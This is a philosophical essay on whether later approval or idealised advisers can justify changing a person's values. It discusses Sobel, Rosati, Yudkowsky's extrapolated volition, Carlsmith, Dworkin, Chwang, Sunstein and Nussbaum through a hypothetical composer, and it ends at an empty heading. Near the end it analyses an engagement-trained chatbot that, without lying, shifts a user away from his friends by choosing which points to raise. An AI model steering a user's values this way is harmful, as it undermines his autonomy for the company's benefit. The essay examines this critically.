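David Sobel thinks that even a perfect presentation would leave something out, because people can be vividly aware of the facts and still be "dead to the import" of them until they have a certain experience. Villiger quotes this passage, which anticipates Paul's work on transformative experience. If that is true of some lives, the adviser has to live them to judge them.

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel argues that no single adviser could properly compare two lives by living both. If she lived them one after the other, the first would affect how she experienced the second. After forty years of composing, she might find a calm evening a relief, or a waste of time, in a way that someone new to it would not. Sobel therefore considers a version in which the adviser lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and then gets all her memories back.

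Amnesia keeps the first life from affecting how the adviser experiences the second, but she still has to compare them afterward from a particular point of view. The treated years will look empty to her if she cares about music when her memories return, and the composing years will look like decades of worry if she doesn't. Suddenly remembering a life from a new point of view may also be very different from having lived it. Sobel adds that the process might drive the adviser mad. One could stipulate that she stays sane, but anyone able to stay sane through it might be too unlike Ana to advise her.

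A defender can reply that people do something like this in ordinary life. A woman of fifty may remember how much her first love mattered to her at sixteen, no longer feel it, and still give her daughter sensible advice. Likewise, the adviser needs only enough understanding of the two lives to rank them, not a perfect memory of both. This is a good reply when one life is clearly better by most standards. But in Ana's case the ranking depends on how much music matters, and the adviser's view of that will depend on whether she still loves music.

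Sobel's simplest objection, which doesn't depend on memory, is that people's outlooks change, so each person has many possible advisers, one for each time in their life, and these advisers may disagree. Full information might raise the score today's Ana gives a treated year from 2 to 4 and lower the score the treated Ana gives it from 9 to 8, but the two would still give opposite advice.

In response, the post that crazy88 co-wrote proposes a parliament of possible selves, a model based on an idea of Nick Bostrom's. A computer would simulate versions of the person from different starting times and along different paths, and some of these versions would vote and trade with one another. No member would have to live more than one life, so none would need amnesia.

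Suppose Ana's parliament has two members, the composer and the patient, and that full information doesn't change their scores. Their vote is tied, one to one. Someone then proposes a milder treatment that would make Ana a little calmer and a little less devoted to music.

| Outcome | Composer's score | Patient's score |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 6 | 3 |
| Full treatment | 2 | 9 |
| Coin toss between the two | 4 | 6 |
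| Milder treatment | 5 | 7 |

If a deadlock meant tossing a coin, both members would prefer the milder treatment to the toss, and they could agree on it without deciding whether a point on one scale is worth a point on the other. But if a deadlock meant no treatment, the composer would reject the milder treatment, because it would give her a 5 when she could have a 6 without it. If a deadlock meant full treatment, the patient would reject the milder one because full treatment would give her a 9. The result therefore depends on what happens in a deadlock, and someone outside the parliament has to decide that.

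The post concedes that no member could compare her own life with all the others, and that a parliament chosen at random might be full of people driven mad by their lives. It defends the parliament as only a way of estimating what someone values, whereas Railton's theory defines a person's good and so has to be right in every case. That defence is reasonable if there is a definite fact about what someone values, but Ana's two selves may disagree because there is no such fact about her.

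### Why should Ana listen?

Suppose a single adviser could understand both lives. Connie Rosati, in a 1995 paper, asks why the original person should care what the adviser wants. Norlin (1995), who reviewed the paper, illustrates the argument with a man who freely points out his friends' faults. His adviser has to feel for the friends to understand how much this hurts them, and so will want him to be kinder. But if the man has no empathy, he may care no more about this than someone who hates chocolate would care about the wishes of an imaginary self obsessed with it.

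Rosati also doubts that such an adviser is possible. Choosing between flavours of ice cream leaves a person's tastes unchanged, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness means developing or stifling certain sensibilities. As Norlin explains the argument, anyone who could fully appreciate both lives would be so much of a chameleon that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference. Ana's adviser would have to feel what a quartet is like both for someone who lives for music and for someone who is bored by it.

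Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such a person is hard to imagine. He also points out that her arguments apply to *full* information. He thinks Rosati might accept a more modest theory, which asks what Ana would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing. Ana would have less reason to feel alienated from this adviser, who would be Ana herself when rested and well informed.

Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends the original theory against a related argument of Rosati's. Rosati thinks the theory identifies people with their current motivations, and so can't properly handle questions about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu replies that people's ideals are part of their motivations. If Ana is ashamed of her temper and wants to be more patient, an adviser who starts from her motivations has to take that ideal into account.

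Both replies make the adviser more like Ana, which makes the advice less independent. Ana's ideal is to be someone for whom music matters, so an adviser who shares it will probably tell her to refuse, much as Ana would herself. An adviser who has outgrown the ideal could give independent advice, but Ana would have less reason to take it. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* argues more generally that the appeal of such theories comes from two intuitions, one about motivation and one about knowledge, and that no single theory can satisfy both.

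### Would a posthuman life be good for us?

The gap between adviser and person is greatest when the life being judged isn't human. Bostrom calls a being posthuman if its health, intellect or emotional capacities go far beyond anything people can now reach without new technology. He argues that such a life might be good for us by values we already hold but cannot yet apply. He draws on the philosopher David Lewis's theory that something is a value for you if you would want to want it once you were fully acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. Humans may be no more able to appreciate posthuman goods than chimpanzees are to appreciate philosophy, but on Lewis's theory those goods could still be values for us today.

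Nicholas Agar replies that a posthuman life may be good only for the beings we would become. We might have to become posthuman to be fully acquainted with that life, and by then we would be judging it as creatures that care about different things. This is close to Rosati's worry about authority. Sobel similarly objects that an adviser who had known a far better existence might see an ordinary human life as people see life after a severe brain injury, and conclude that her ordinary self would be better off dead. She might conclude this only because of the contrast, even if the life was a good one.

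Bostrom's defenders can compare becoming posthuman to growing up. A six-year-old can't see the attraction of marriage or philosophy, yet few people would say that these are good only for adults. Agar could answer that a child's values are still forming, while an adult who becomes posthuman may lose attachments that took decades to develop.

I expect the answer to vary with the enhancement. Suppose a new kind of ear let Ana hear harmonies that no human can hear, and she loved them for the same reasons that she loves quartets now. Bostrom's description would fit her well, since she would be like the diner who discovers a new cuisine. If a larger mind made all music seem trivial to her and gave her some pleasure that she can't now imagine, Agar's description would fit better. Some cases fall between the two, because people do outgrow things. An adult bored by nursery rhymes can still hear everything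 in them. If the posthuman Ana could still hear everything in quartets, her indifference might be a sign of growth rather than the loss of capacity that Mill described.

### An AI that works out what people would want

In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a similar standard for a very powerful AI, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would act on what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. A comment on the post that crazy88 co-wrote explains the basic method. The AI builds an accurate model of how someone makes decisions, replaces the person's false beliefs with its own better ones, and runs the model again to find, for example, that the person who was about to drink bleach would ask for water instead.

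Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, recounts Bostrom's example of how an AI could pursue a goal it doesn't fully know. Its programmers tell it to realise whatever values someone has described in a letter inside an envelope. The goal never changes, though the AI's beliefs about it may improve. Yudkowsky's proposal replaces the letter with what people would want after extrapolation.

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith objected that there may be no single answer, because different ways of idealising a person can give different ones. If a robot's goal were stored in one part of its program, engineers could make the robot better informed and check that the goal had stayed the same. Carlsmith thinks human values are more like a tangle of desires, habits and intuitions. The idealising procedure is supposed to turn this tangle into a coherent set of values. That set doesn't exist beforehand,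 so nobody can choose the procedure by checking whether it preserves the set.

One of his examples closely resembles Ana's clinic. In it, people who spend time in a machine that produces bliss typically come to regard that time as the highest good. Should an idealised self have tried the machine? If she hasn't, she may not know what she is missing. If she has, she will probably recommend it, but people outside may think it has made her an addict.

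Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing a procedure:

- **By a neutral standard.** Full information is the obvious candidate, but facts alone don't tell people how to resolve a conflict between two things they care about. The order in which they learn the facts may also affect where they end up.
- **By the person's actual attitudes.** Ana might trust a month of reading and long talks with former patients. But people can be torn between procedures, or favour bad ones, such as a procedure that settles their beliefs before they have learned much.
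- **By the person's idealised attitudes.** This is circular, and far too many procedures would pass. Someone who brainwashed you could make you believe that the brainwashing had opened your eyes.

The last of these has the same problem as self-endorsing change. Ana today might insist that no competent adviser would have chosen the treatment, but after having it she might insist that any properly informed adviser would have.

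Carlsmith also asks how far people should trust an idealised self they can't understand. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose favourite world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. This being can't explain why it prefers this world, but says it would be a terrible mistake to create a world of happy puppies instead. Carlsmith can't tell whether the being has discovered something precious or gone badly wrong.

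The most promising reply is that the procedures may agree often enough to be useful. Carlsmith accepts that hardly any of his plausible idealised selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks, so he would be making a mistake if he did. Similarly, every version of Ana would presumably reject a treatment that had the clinic's effects and also caused constant pain. Where the versions disagree, he thinks people can treat them as advisers and decide for themselves which to follow. Ana can do that, but an AI acting for her would have to choose for her. A designer who built one procedure into the AI would largely settle the answer in advance, much like a designer who had it judge every outcome by a single chosen reward function.

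Yudkowsky expected people's extrapolated wishes to conflict in some cases, and his definition relies on them only where they converge. If Ana's informed selves disagreed about the treatment, they would give the AI no instruction to treat her. The AI would presumably leave her alone and she would go on composing, which is what she wants by her present values.

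## Does later approval justify what others did to you?

If Ana refuses the treatment and her husband slips the drug into her coffee, she will probably thank him a year later. He might then argue that her thanks make up for her refusal. Parents reason similarly when they take a screaming seven-year-old to the dentist and expect her to be glad of her teeth at thirty. Later consent is approval that someone gives only after an intervention and that the intervener uses to justify it.

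Gerald Dworkin (1972), in *Paternalism*, defended parental control partly by appealing to the child's later approval. By paternalism he meant, roughly, interfering with people's liberty only for their own good. Dworkin thought that parents may restrict children, and often have a duty to, because children lack some of the capacities needed for rational decisions and face serious dangers. He also described parents as wagering that the child will one day see the wisdom of the restrictions. He called this "future-oriented consent", which depends on what the child will come to welcome rather than what the child welcomes now.

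Dworkin introduced the wager as a moral limit on parents' power. The child's immaturity gives parents their reason to act, and the wager rules out restrictions that the grown child would never accept. But parents can evade this limit by shaping what the child will later approve of. Suppose one father makes his daughter brush her teeth, and another raises his daughter to believe that whatever he does is right. Both can expect later approval, and the second can be more certain of it. Dworkin's contrast between what a child welcomes now and what she will welcome later doesn't distinguish the two cases, because neither daughter welcomes the restrictions at the time.

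### Converting people against their will

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined two people of sound mind who hold different religious or philosophical beliefs. A psychological process, imposed on both against their wishes, would convert each to the other's view, and in time each would sincerely accept the new belief. Rawls held that this later acceptance would not make it permissible to impose the process on them.

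Because the two people exchange beliefs, their approval is useless as evidence that the process improves anyone's judgement. If the process leads one of them to the truth, it leads the other away, yet both are equally satisfied afterward.

Rawls based his ban on the conversions on his general method, which is to work out what principles people would agree on if they didn't know their own beliefs, talents or place in society. He thought they would accept some paternalism, as protection for times when their reason or will fails them, but would also want to protect their convictions, whatever those turned out to be. He therefore allowed paternalism only when a person's reason or will has evidently failed, and only if the intervention follows what others know of the person's settled aims. If others don't know those aims, they should go by what Rawls called primary goods, such as liberty and income,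 which are useful to people with almost any aims. He warned that paternalism must not license "assaults on one's convictions and character" merely because the person is likely to consent later.

The converts meet neither condition, and neither does Ana. She reasons well, and music is her most settled aim. If she were delirious with fever and refusing antibiotics, her husband could meet both conditions by giving her the drugs anyway. Her thanks the following week would be good evidence that he had understood what she wanted, but he would have been justified even if she had never thanked him.

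A drawback of Rawls's conditions is that they would also protect a clear-headed member of a cruel sect from a forced conversion that almost everyone outside the sect would welcome. Outsiders could still argue with him or stop him from hurting others, but they couldn't convert him by force for his own good.

### Carter's rule and the trouble with education

Rosemary Carter gave consent a larger role than Dworkin or Rawls had. In *A justification of paternalism*, Carter (1974) argued that interference needs the person's consent, before or after, or at least a disposition to consent once someone has supplied a missing fact or corrected a mistake in logic. She held that this consent is also enough to justify the interference, unless it comes from ignorance or faulty logic or the intervener obtained it by "warping" the person's preferences. *Justifying Paternalism* (Carter, 1977) again based the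 justification on actual consent.

Without the exception for warping, anyone who could make a person approve afterward could authorise their own intervention. Ana's husband wouldn't need her permission to drug her, because the drug would make her approve later. But it is hard to say what counts as warping, because the rule can't exclude all consent that the intervention helped to cause. If a stranger drags a man out of the path of a bus, the man approves partly because he is still alive to do so, and nobody thinks this invalidates his approval. The rescue didn't change what he wants, however, so a narrower rule could allow his consent. It would exclude consent only when the intervention changed the preferences by which the person now judges it.

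That version handles the case of Ana and the bus, but it also seems to apply to schooling. A girl whose teachers make her read novels may come to love novels and approve of her teachers for that reason. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, credits Haley Richmond with the point that this happens in almost any successful upbringing. Parents restrict their children and also instil the values by which the children later judge the restrictions, as religious cults do with their members.

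Chwang argues that when brainwashing changes someone's mind, their earlier opinion should count for more. This settles Ana's case but not the schoolgirl's, since small children often have no earlier opinion. For them, Chwang looks at how the approval came about. Brainwashing bypasses a person's rational faculties, whereas the approval of someone held back from an unsafe bridge still depends on those faculties. He admits that his line between acceptable and unacceptable causes of approval is vague.

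His distinction works fairly well for older pupils. A school that teaches them to weigh evidence also enables them to turn against the school, and some do. It works less well for a four-year-old, who learns to share through praise, habit and scolding, with very little argument. If consent counts only when it comes through reasoning, parents can't use it to justify much of how they raise young children.

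Parents may not need a child's later approval to justify educating her. On Dworkin's account, they act because the child cannot yet look after herself, and they could add that every child picks up some values from somebody. Education could then still be justified under Carter's rule, but a parent could no longer say "she's grateful, so we were right", and would have to explain why these values were good ones to give a child. Ana's husband can't use the parents' other defence, because Ana already has values of her own.

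### Being glad and giving consent

Ana's thanks may not amount to consent. In one of Chwang's examples, a prankster throws your bag into a river, and neither of you knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into it. Once you learn this, you can be glad that the bag is gone and still demand that the prankster pay for it. Chwang concludes that consent is an attitude of not minding, in which people give up their claim to compensation, rather than gratitude or even approval. The treated Ana could likewise tell her husband that she has never been happier but that he had no right to do what he did.

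Chwang thinks consent in this sense can sometimes justify an earlier act. His main strategy is to show that each objection to later consent applies equally to prior consent. Donald Van De Veer, for example, objected that lightning might kill the person before they could consent, so whether the act was right would depend on luck. Chwang replies that luck can interfere with prior consent too. A surgeon may operate after someone has tricked her into thinking the patient agreed. If we excuse the surgeon because she had good reason to believe the patient had agreed, we should also excuse an intervener who had good reason to expect consent later.

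This reply meets the objection about luck, but it makes later consent easier to claim for interveners who have more control over people's minds. Doctors who admit psychiatric patients by force can't be very confident of later approval, since many patients still don't approve months afterward. The clinic can be more confident because its drug is stronger. Whether the clinic's intervention is justified then depends entirely on Chwang's condition about causes, which is vague.

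The hardest case for Chwang is a seducer who forces himself on women who refuse him, expecting them not to mind afterward. Chwang first suggests that people may condemn this man because they imagine the women as glad rather than as truly consenting. He then grants that the man commits rape, and explains this by a special rule for sex, under which a refusal outweighs consent given at another time. The rule also explains why a woman who agreed yesterday can refuse today. But it is unclear why sex should be the only exception. Giving someone a drug that replaces what they most care about is at least as intimate as most things one person can do to another. If refusals have extra weight in intimate matters, Ana's refusal should outweigh whatever she says a year later.

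Chwang's best example is Mill's public officer, who sees someone about to cross an unsafe bridge and has no time to warn him. The officer may seize the man, and Chwang thinks the man's later consent explains why. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* instead explains it by the man's ignorance of the danger. This seems closer to the truth, because the officer would still have acted rightly even if the man had complained about it for years. If there had been time to shout a warning, the officer would have been wrong to hold him back. Once the man knows the risk, ignorance is no longer a reason to hold him, so this defence doesn't justify drugging a well-informed composer.

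### The "as judged by themselves" test

Governments and employers now often use reminders, warning labels and default options to steer people's behaviour while leaving them free to choose something else. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised the term "nudge" for such measures and proposed that they should make choosers better off "as judged by themselves". In *'Better Off, as Judged by Themselves'*, Sunstein (2017) asks whether people's judgement before the nudge or after it should count, and sorts the cases into three categories.

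| Category | Example | Before the nudge | After the nudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear prior preference | Luke has heart disease, and his doctor texts him reminders to take his medicine | Wants to take it but forgets | Glad |
| Self-control problem | Ted smokes, and sees pictures of lung cancer on the packets | Wishes he had never started | Has quit, and is glad |
| Preference that the nudge creates | Mary gets a basic or a generous health plan by default | No preference | Prefers whichever plan she got |

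The first two categories cause little trouble because the earlier and later verdicts agree. The economist Robert Sugden doubted that many people admit to problems of self-control, so Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had one. Of these, 70% said they did and 22% said they didn't. Sunstein calls this preliminary, and he probably raised the figure by first telling people that many others believe they have a self-control issue, large or small. People who admit to a problem, such as eating too many biscuits, also may not want the government's help with it.

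In the third category, Mary's basic plan is cheap but covers less. If she gets it by default, she prefers it, and if she gets the generous plan by default, she prefers that. Both defaults pass the test, so it doesn't help whoever has to choose between them. Sunstein's patient Thomas is in a similar position. He can't decide whether to have a risky operation, and he follows his doctor's advice whichever way the doctor frames the risks. Mary and Thomas resemble the people in Howard's examples who would be glad either way, except that someone else is choosing the outcome for them.

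The test still rules out some interventions. Gretchen likes the high-calorie meals in her employer's cafeteria until the employer moves the salads to the front, and then she eats salad and likes that. Sunstein says the nudge would have failed the test if she had hated the salad. But the test is weakest against the most powerful interventions. If only the later verdict counted, the clinic's drug would pass easily, because hardly anyone who takes it dislikes the result. Sunstein himself is uneasy about this, and recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero loves Big Brother. He still thinks later approval matters insofar as the aim is people's subjective welfare.

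Jonathan is a harder case because he starts with a clear preference. He likes to phone friends and do business while driving to work. After seeing vivid warnings, he stops and can't imagine why anyone would do it. His later verdict deserves more weight if the warnings taught him how dangerous it was, as with the diner who discovers a new cuisine. If he already understood the danger and the warnings only frightened him, he is closer to Ana. Sunstein doesn't say which of these happened.

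When the test gives no answer, Sunstein suggests either investigating people's welfare directly or finding out what informed people choose when they have to choose for themselves. The second method suits Mary. Her employer could explain both plans to 100 new staff and make each pick one. If 80 picked the generous plan, it would be a sensible default for people who don't want to think about it. Researchers could use the same method on composers, but none of them would have had the treatment yet, so they would choose by their present values. The method would therefore favour the earlier verdict without any reason for doing so.

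### How much can welfare settle?

Sunstein returned to the problem with L. A. Paul, who had argued that people can't know beforehand what they are choosing when they become parents or, in her thought experiment, vampires. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) find the test attractive because it respects people's own judgements and promotes their welfare, so far as they are best placed to know what makes them better off. But they concede that it gives no unique answer for transformative experiences, because people might be happy with whichever option they chose. They think standards of welfare could resolve this, despite serious questions about incommensurability, the lack of a common scale for comparing two goods.

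The word "possible" seems about right. For Mary's health plans, an employer could compare the bills, untreated illness and worry of similar people on each plan. Most theories of welfare would give the same answer about which results were better, and about a nudge into a life of constant pain. But they give different answers about Ana's treatment, so a health ministry that settled the matter by measuring happiness would have chosen a theory of welfare for her.

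If officials fell back on their own theory of welfare whenever people's values might change, that would also change the purpose of the test, which Sunstein says is to discipline paternalism. He compares a good nudge to a satnav, which may find a better route than the driver would but leaves the destination to her. He accepts that this is paternalism, though of means rather than ends. Officials who relied on their own theory would be choosing the destination too, in the cases where that choice matters most.

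Pettigrew proposes a replacement in *Nudging for Changing Selves* (2023), which responds to an earlier version of Paul and Sunstein's argument. Roughly, he would have governments score each option by the values the person would hold at different times if they took it, then combine those scores. A nudge is acceptable if it steers the person toward the option with the higher combined score. Later approval therefore counts, but so do the values the person held beforehand.

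Suppose a ministry books every composer in for the treatment but lets them cancel. Ana is busy and might never cancel. If she has the treatment, she scores a treated year at 2 by her present values and 9 by her later ones, which gives a combined score of 5.5 with equal weights. If she doesn't have it, her values stay roughly the same and she scores an untreated year at 6 throughout, so the combined score is 6. The ministry therefore shouldn't book her in. Even if the drug were strong enough to raise her later score to the maximum of 10, the two options would only tie.

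This improves on a test based only on the later verdict. But if the ministry gave Ana's later values twice the weight of her present ones, treatment would score about 6.7 and win. Pettigrew's test therefore needs a defensible way to weigh earlier and later values. His theory of personal choice has the same problem, but it is more pressing here because the ministry sets the weights instead of Ana. A ministry that wanted calmer citizens would have a motive to favour the later values.

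### Why choosing for someone else is different

If the same weights applied whoever was deciding, Ana's husband could justifiably drug her whenever it would be rational for her to take the drug herself. Most people would reject this, and Mill's work suggests several reasons. According to Dworkin, Mill argued that people usually know their own feelings and circumstances far better than others do, and care more about their own wellbeing. Dworkin also finds in Mill the argument that being able to choose is good whether or not one chooses wisely.

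The argument from knowledge is weak in Ana's case, because the clinic can predict her feelings very accurately. The argument from motives is stronger, since her husband may just want more of her company. Interveners who can change people's values also lose the usual way of learning about their mistakes. People complain when a ministry moves them into bad housing, but if it gives them a drug that makes them content with whatever it does, they will thank it, and it may never learn that it did anything wrong.

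Dworkin asked for two safeguards against the ignorance and ill will of lawmakers. The authorities must bear a heavy burden of proof, on the principle that it is "better two men ruin themselves than one man be unjustly deprived of liberty." They must also use the least restrictive means, even if it costs much more. A ministry worried about overworked composers would have to try better pay or treatment for anxiety before it considered ending their interest in music.

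By contrast, Davies (2017) argues in *Paternalism and Evaluative Shift* that three common objections to paternalism lose their force when someone's outlook is going to change significantly. The objections are that paternalism is arrogant about what other people value, that it makes their lives go worse, and that it is disrespectful. One of his examples, taken from Paul Bou-Habib, is a young person who cares so much about youth that she would accept great losses in old age for small gains now. She is not mistaken about her present values, but by old age she may see things very differently. Davies thinks it is permissible for others to stop her from ruining her later life. He would extend this to some cases where the change is only a risk, if the harm would be serious enough.

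The objections are weaker when the state makes the young woman pay into a pension. Her expertise about what she wants at twenty-five gives her no special authority over what she will want at seventy. The state overrules her at twenty-five in order to serve her at seventy, so respect for her doesn't clearly count against the pension. Davies adds that without it, others may have to rescue her from poverty later, and that they may choose whichever course costs them less.

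Davies's argument gives Ana's husband less support than it seems to. The young woman will grow old whether or not anyone makes her save, so the pension is for someone she will become anyway. The contented Ana who would thank her husband will exist only if he drugs her, and if he leaves her alone, no later Ana will suffer for it. Davies gives good reasons to protect values a person will come to hold anyway, but creating new values needs a further argument.

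Sunstein's cafeteria raises another challenge. The employer has to put some food at the front, just as Mary's employer has to decide what happens to staff who never fill in the form. No arrangement in such cases leaves people's preferences untouched, so influencing them can't be a special wrong. But this applies only where some influence is unavoidable, and Mary's husband can avoid it by simply making the coffee.

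One can also object that Ana does something similar to another person when she takes the drug herself, since the treated woman has no say in becoming who she is. Mill was wary of people deciding irrevocably what would be best for them in the distant future, and he argued that no one should be allowed to sell themselves into slavery. Dworkin accordingly suggests that rational people would agree to some protection against their own far-reaching, dangerous and irreversible decisions, such as an enforced waiting period before suicide. If Ana asked for the treatment, a clinic could reasonably make her wait a few months and ask again. This narrows the gap between choosing for oneself and choosing for others by restricting what Ana may do to herself, and it doesn't permit her husband to do anything more.

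## Does it matter how the new values came about?

If Ana's husband drugs her, her thanks count for little because the drug produced them. But everyone's values have causes, and hardly anyone concludes that all approval is worthless. Philosophers have tried to work out which causes discredit a preference, and much of their work concerns people who came to like what they had because they could get nothing better.

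Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued 2016) calls preferences adaptive when people form them by adjusting what they want to what they can have. The standard example is the fox in the fable, who can't reach some ripe grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster uses the fox to raise a problem for utilitarians. If welfare is only a matter of getting what one wants, the fox loses nothing by going without the grapes, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he believes he will never get any, so his opinion is a poor justification for keeping them from him.

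Elster doesn't object to every adjustment. Stoics and Buddhists train themselves to want less, and they know what they are doing and why. Elster calls this character planning, whereas the fox's change happens without his noticing. Elster thought that people who adjust without noticing tend to devalue what they can't have, while people who plan their character tend to learn to enjoy what they can have. Suppose the fox rates grapes at 8 and the beetles he can catch at 4. If he talks the grapes down to 3, his frustration ends but his dinner is still worth 4. If he trains himself to enjoy beetles, his dinner might rise to 7, and he could still admit that the grapes are sweet.

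One way to tell adaptation from learning, which Elster also discussed, is to see whether the old preference returns when the options do. If the fox wants grapes again once someone leans a ladder against the vine, he had only adapted. If he had once eaten some and found them sour, the ladder would make no difference. People rated life with a colostomy highly only while they had one. By this test, that pattern looks like adaptation, though faulty memory could also explain it.

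Ana's later values are not adaptive in Elster's sense. Elster's fox stops wanting the grapes after he finds that he can't reach them, whereas Ana, a composer, could still sit down at her piano after treatment but no longer wants to. In both cases, though, something changed what they want, and people then cite the new wants to justify what happened.

### Contentment with very little

*Women and Human Development* (2000), which draws on Martha Nussbaum's visits to India, argues for discounting contentment that comes from adapting to deprivation. Jayamma, who worked at a brick kiln in Kerala, carried bricks for decades while men moved up to better-paid work, and she accepted this as the way things were. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, malnourished women without reliable clean water did not think of themselves as deprived until a government programme encouraged them to discuss their lives.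 Afterward they were less satisfied and demanded more, so judging the programme by their satisfaction would have made it look like a failure.

Nussbaum concludes that satisfaction is a bad guide to what governments owe people. She proposes a list of capabilities that everyone should have, such as being able to live in good health, get an education and own property. She thinks governments should guarantee these opportunities but leave people free not to use them, so someone with plenty of food may still fast. In her view, an employer can't defend Jayamma's wages on the grounds that she doesn't mind them, but this doesn't justify forcing contented people into a different life.

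In 2009 Donald Bruckner replied that philosophers dismiss too many adaptive preferences as irrational. A runner whose knees give out may take up swimming and come to love it, and her love of swimming isn't irrational just because she would still be running if she could. For Bruckner, adaptive preferences are worth pursuing if the person endorses them on reflection. The swimmer would probably endorse hers, but the fox probably would not endorse his if he had to admit why he had called the grapes sour. Jayamma is a harder case. If she still approved of her wages after careful thought, her view would seem to meet Bruckner's standard, but Nussbaum could answer that years at the kiln had also shaped what she thinks a woman can reasonably expect.

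Elizabeth Barnes warns that labelling disabled people's preferences "adaptive" can do damage. Many disabled people say that they value their lives and don't want a cure. Other people can dismiss this as adaptation, but they usually have to assume that disability makes a life worse, which these disabled people deny. Observers who accept every complaint as honest but treat all contentment as adaptation will learn nothing from disabled people that might change their own view. Barnes thinks this wrongs disabled people by discounting their testimony about their own lives.

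Nussbaum's argument can still hold despite this warning if it relies on more than people's contentment with few options. The women in Andhra Pradesh changed their minds when they learned more about what they lacked, which is some evidence that their earlier contentment came from ignorance. There is no such evidence for a blind lawyer who knows well what sighted people can do and still values her life as it is.

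Rosa Terlazzo (2017) argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for someone from an earlier standpoint and good for them from a later one. Suppose, for example, that a sixteen-year-old wants to be an engineer but has to leave school and work at a loom. By forty, she loves weaving and has no interest in engineering. Becoming a weaver was worse for her at sixteen than becoming an engineer, which would have changed her just as much, but at forty weaving is better for her than an engineering job she would hate. Terlazzo argues that this holds on most of the widely accepted theories of welfare.

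Her view has sensible practical consequences. People should help the girl stay at school, and nobody should force the woman to give up weaving. The woman can also truthfully say that her life is good without excusing whoever took her out of school. Terlazzo's view might similarly count against making Ana compose again if she had already had the treatment, while still implying that the treatment is bad for Ana now, when she is refusing it.

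### Four tests of a change

Some philosophers deny that the history of a desire matters. Harry Frankfurt held that a desire is a person's own, however it arose, if the person identifies with it, which means roughly that they want to be moved by it. Alfred Mele answered in 1995 with a story about two professors. Ann works day and night on philosophy because she has come to value it above almost everything else. Beth has other interests until their dean hires brainwashers, who secretly give her Ann's values overnight. The next morning, Beth identifies with her new devotion to philosophy as fully as Ann does with hers. Frankfurt's view implies that Beth's devotion is as much her own as Ann's is, but Mele thinks that only Ann's devotion is her own.

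If Mele is right, people need some way to tell changes like Ann's from changes like Beth's. John Christman proposed one in 1991. On his account, a desire is someone's own if they did not resist its development, or would not have resisted had they paid attention to how it was developing. They must also be able to reflect without self-deception and without anything inhibiting their reflection. Beth would have resisted, so her new desires do not count as her own. Christman later asked instead whether people would feel alienated from a desire if they reflected on how they had acquired it. On this version, Beth's desires might count as her own if she learned what the dean had done and was simply grateful. Her earlier and later verdicts would then conflict again, though she would now be judging the method as well as the result.

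Another test, close to the one Chwang used for later consent, is whether the change worked through reasons and experience or bypassed them. This test explains what is wrong with Beth's overnight brainwashing. But antidepressants also bypass reasoning, and many patients feel more like themselves on them. Bypassing seems much less troubling when it restores people's ability to pursue what they already cared about.

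A third test is whether the person wanted to be changed in that way, and the antidepressant passes it. The method matters, because a man may badly want to stop drinking and still object if his wife has him hypnotised in his sleep. A weakness of this test is that it rejects any change the person welcomes afterward but had not wanted beforehand. Few people who fall in love with a place or a person wanted that particular attachment in advance.

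The fourth test is whether people can still revise the result. The option to reverse it is not enough. The clinic might let Ana stop the treatment whenever she liked, but once treated she would not want to. The treatment would pass only if she could still notice what she had lost and be moved by reasons to go back.

The tests are easier to assess on cases that differ in more than one way. Ana still refuses her treatment, so in the table someone else gives it to her. Ruth, who comes from a strict religious farming family, goes to university to study biology and gradually loses her faith. A builder takes painkillers after a back operation and becomes addicted. Omar talks to a chatbot every evening for a year. It never lies to him, but the company has trained it to keep people talking, and by the end of the year he cares much less about seeing his friends.

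| Test | Ana's treatment | Ruth's education | The builder's addiction | Omar's chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would accept the change on learning how it happened | No today, yes once treated | Probably | Probably not | Perhaps not, if he learned what the company had trained it to do |
| Worked through reasons and experience | No | Mostly, with some imitation of her friends | Hardly at all | Yes in each conversation, less clearly over the year |
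| Wanted to be changed in that way | No | Partly, since she wanted to learn but not to lose her faith | No | No, because he had no idea it was happening |
| Can still revise the result | Hardly, because she no longer feels the appeal of music | Yes | With great difficulty | Yes, but less easily as he loses touch with other people |

Ruth's education does best, although she didn't want its most important effect. That result counts against requiring people to want every change in advance, since such a rule would stop universities from teaching anything that might unsettle a student. The builder does badly on every test. Ana's results are similar to his, except that she would approve of how she had changed once she was treated. A stronger drug could presumably make the builder approve too.

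Omar's case is the hardest of the four because he had reasons at every step. Suppose there are twenty sound points about whether to spend less time with friends, ten on each side, all equally strong. Someone who heard all twenty would end up undecided. If the chatbot raises eight points for and two against, and each point changes the odds by a factor of 1.5, Omar will go from even odds to about 92% confident. He has reasoned well and heard nothing false. The fault lies in how the chatbot selected the points, which he would find only by looking at the whole year.

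He might not even be able to tell that his values had changed. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Every session included the same six cases twice. The analysis covered 404 people who gave valid responses in at least three sessions. On average, they changed their answer to a repeated case between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the case was difficult. The sessions took place within about two weeks, and nobody was trying to persuade the participants.

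If Omar answered 100 difficult questions about his priorities before and after his year with the chatbot, fifteen different answers might therefore not be evidence that his values had changed. Keswani and colleagues found that some people seemed to base their decisions on fewer facts about the patients as time went on, while others varied more or less at random. They point out that researchers can learn little from the choices alone about how or why people changed. Applying any of the four tests to Omar would require records of his conversations, and probably of how the company trained the chatbot.

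### Legitimate change and AI

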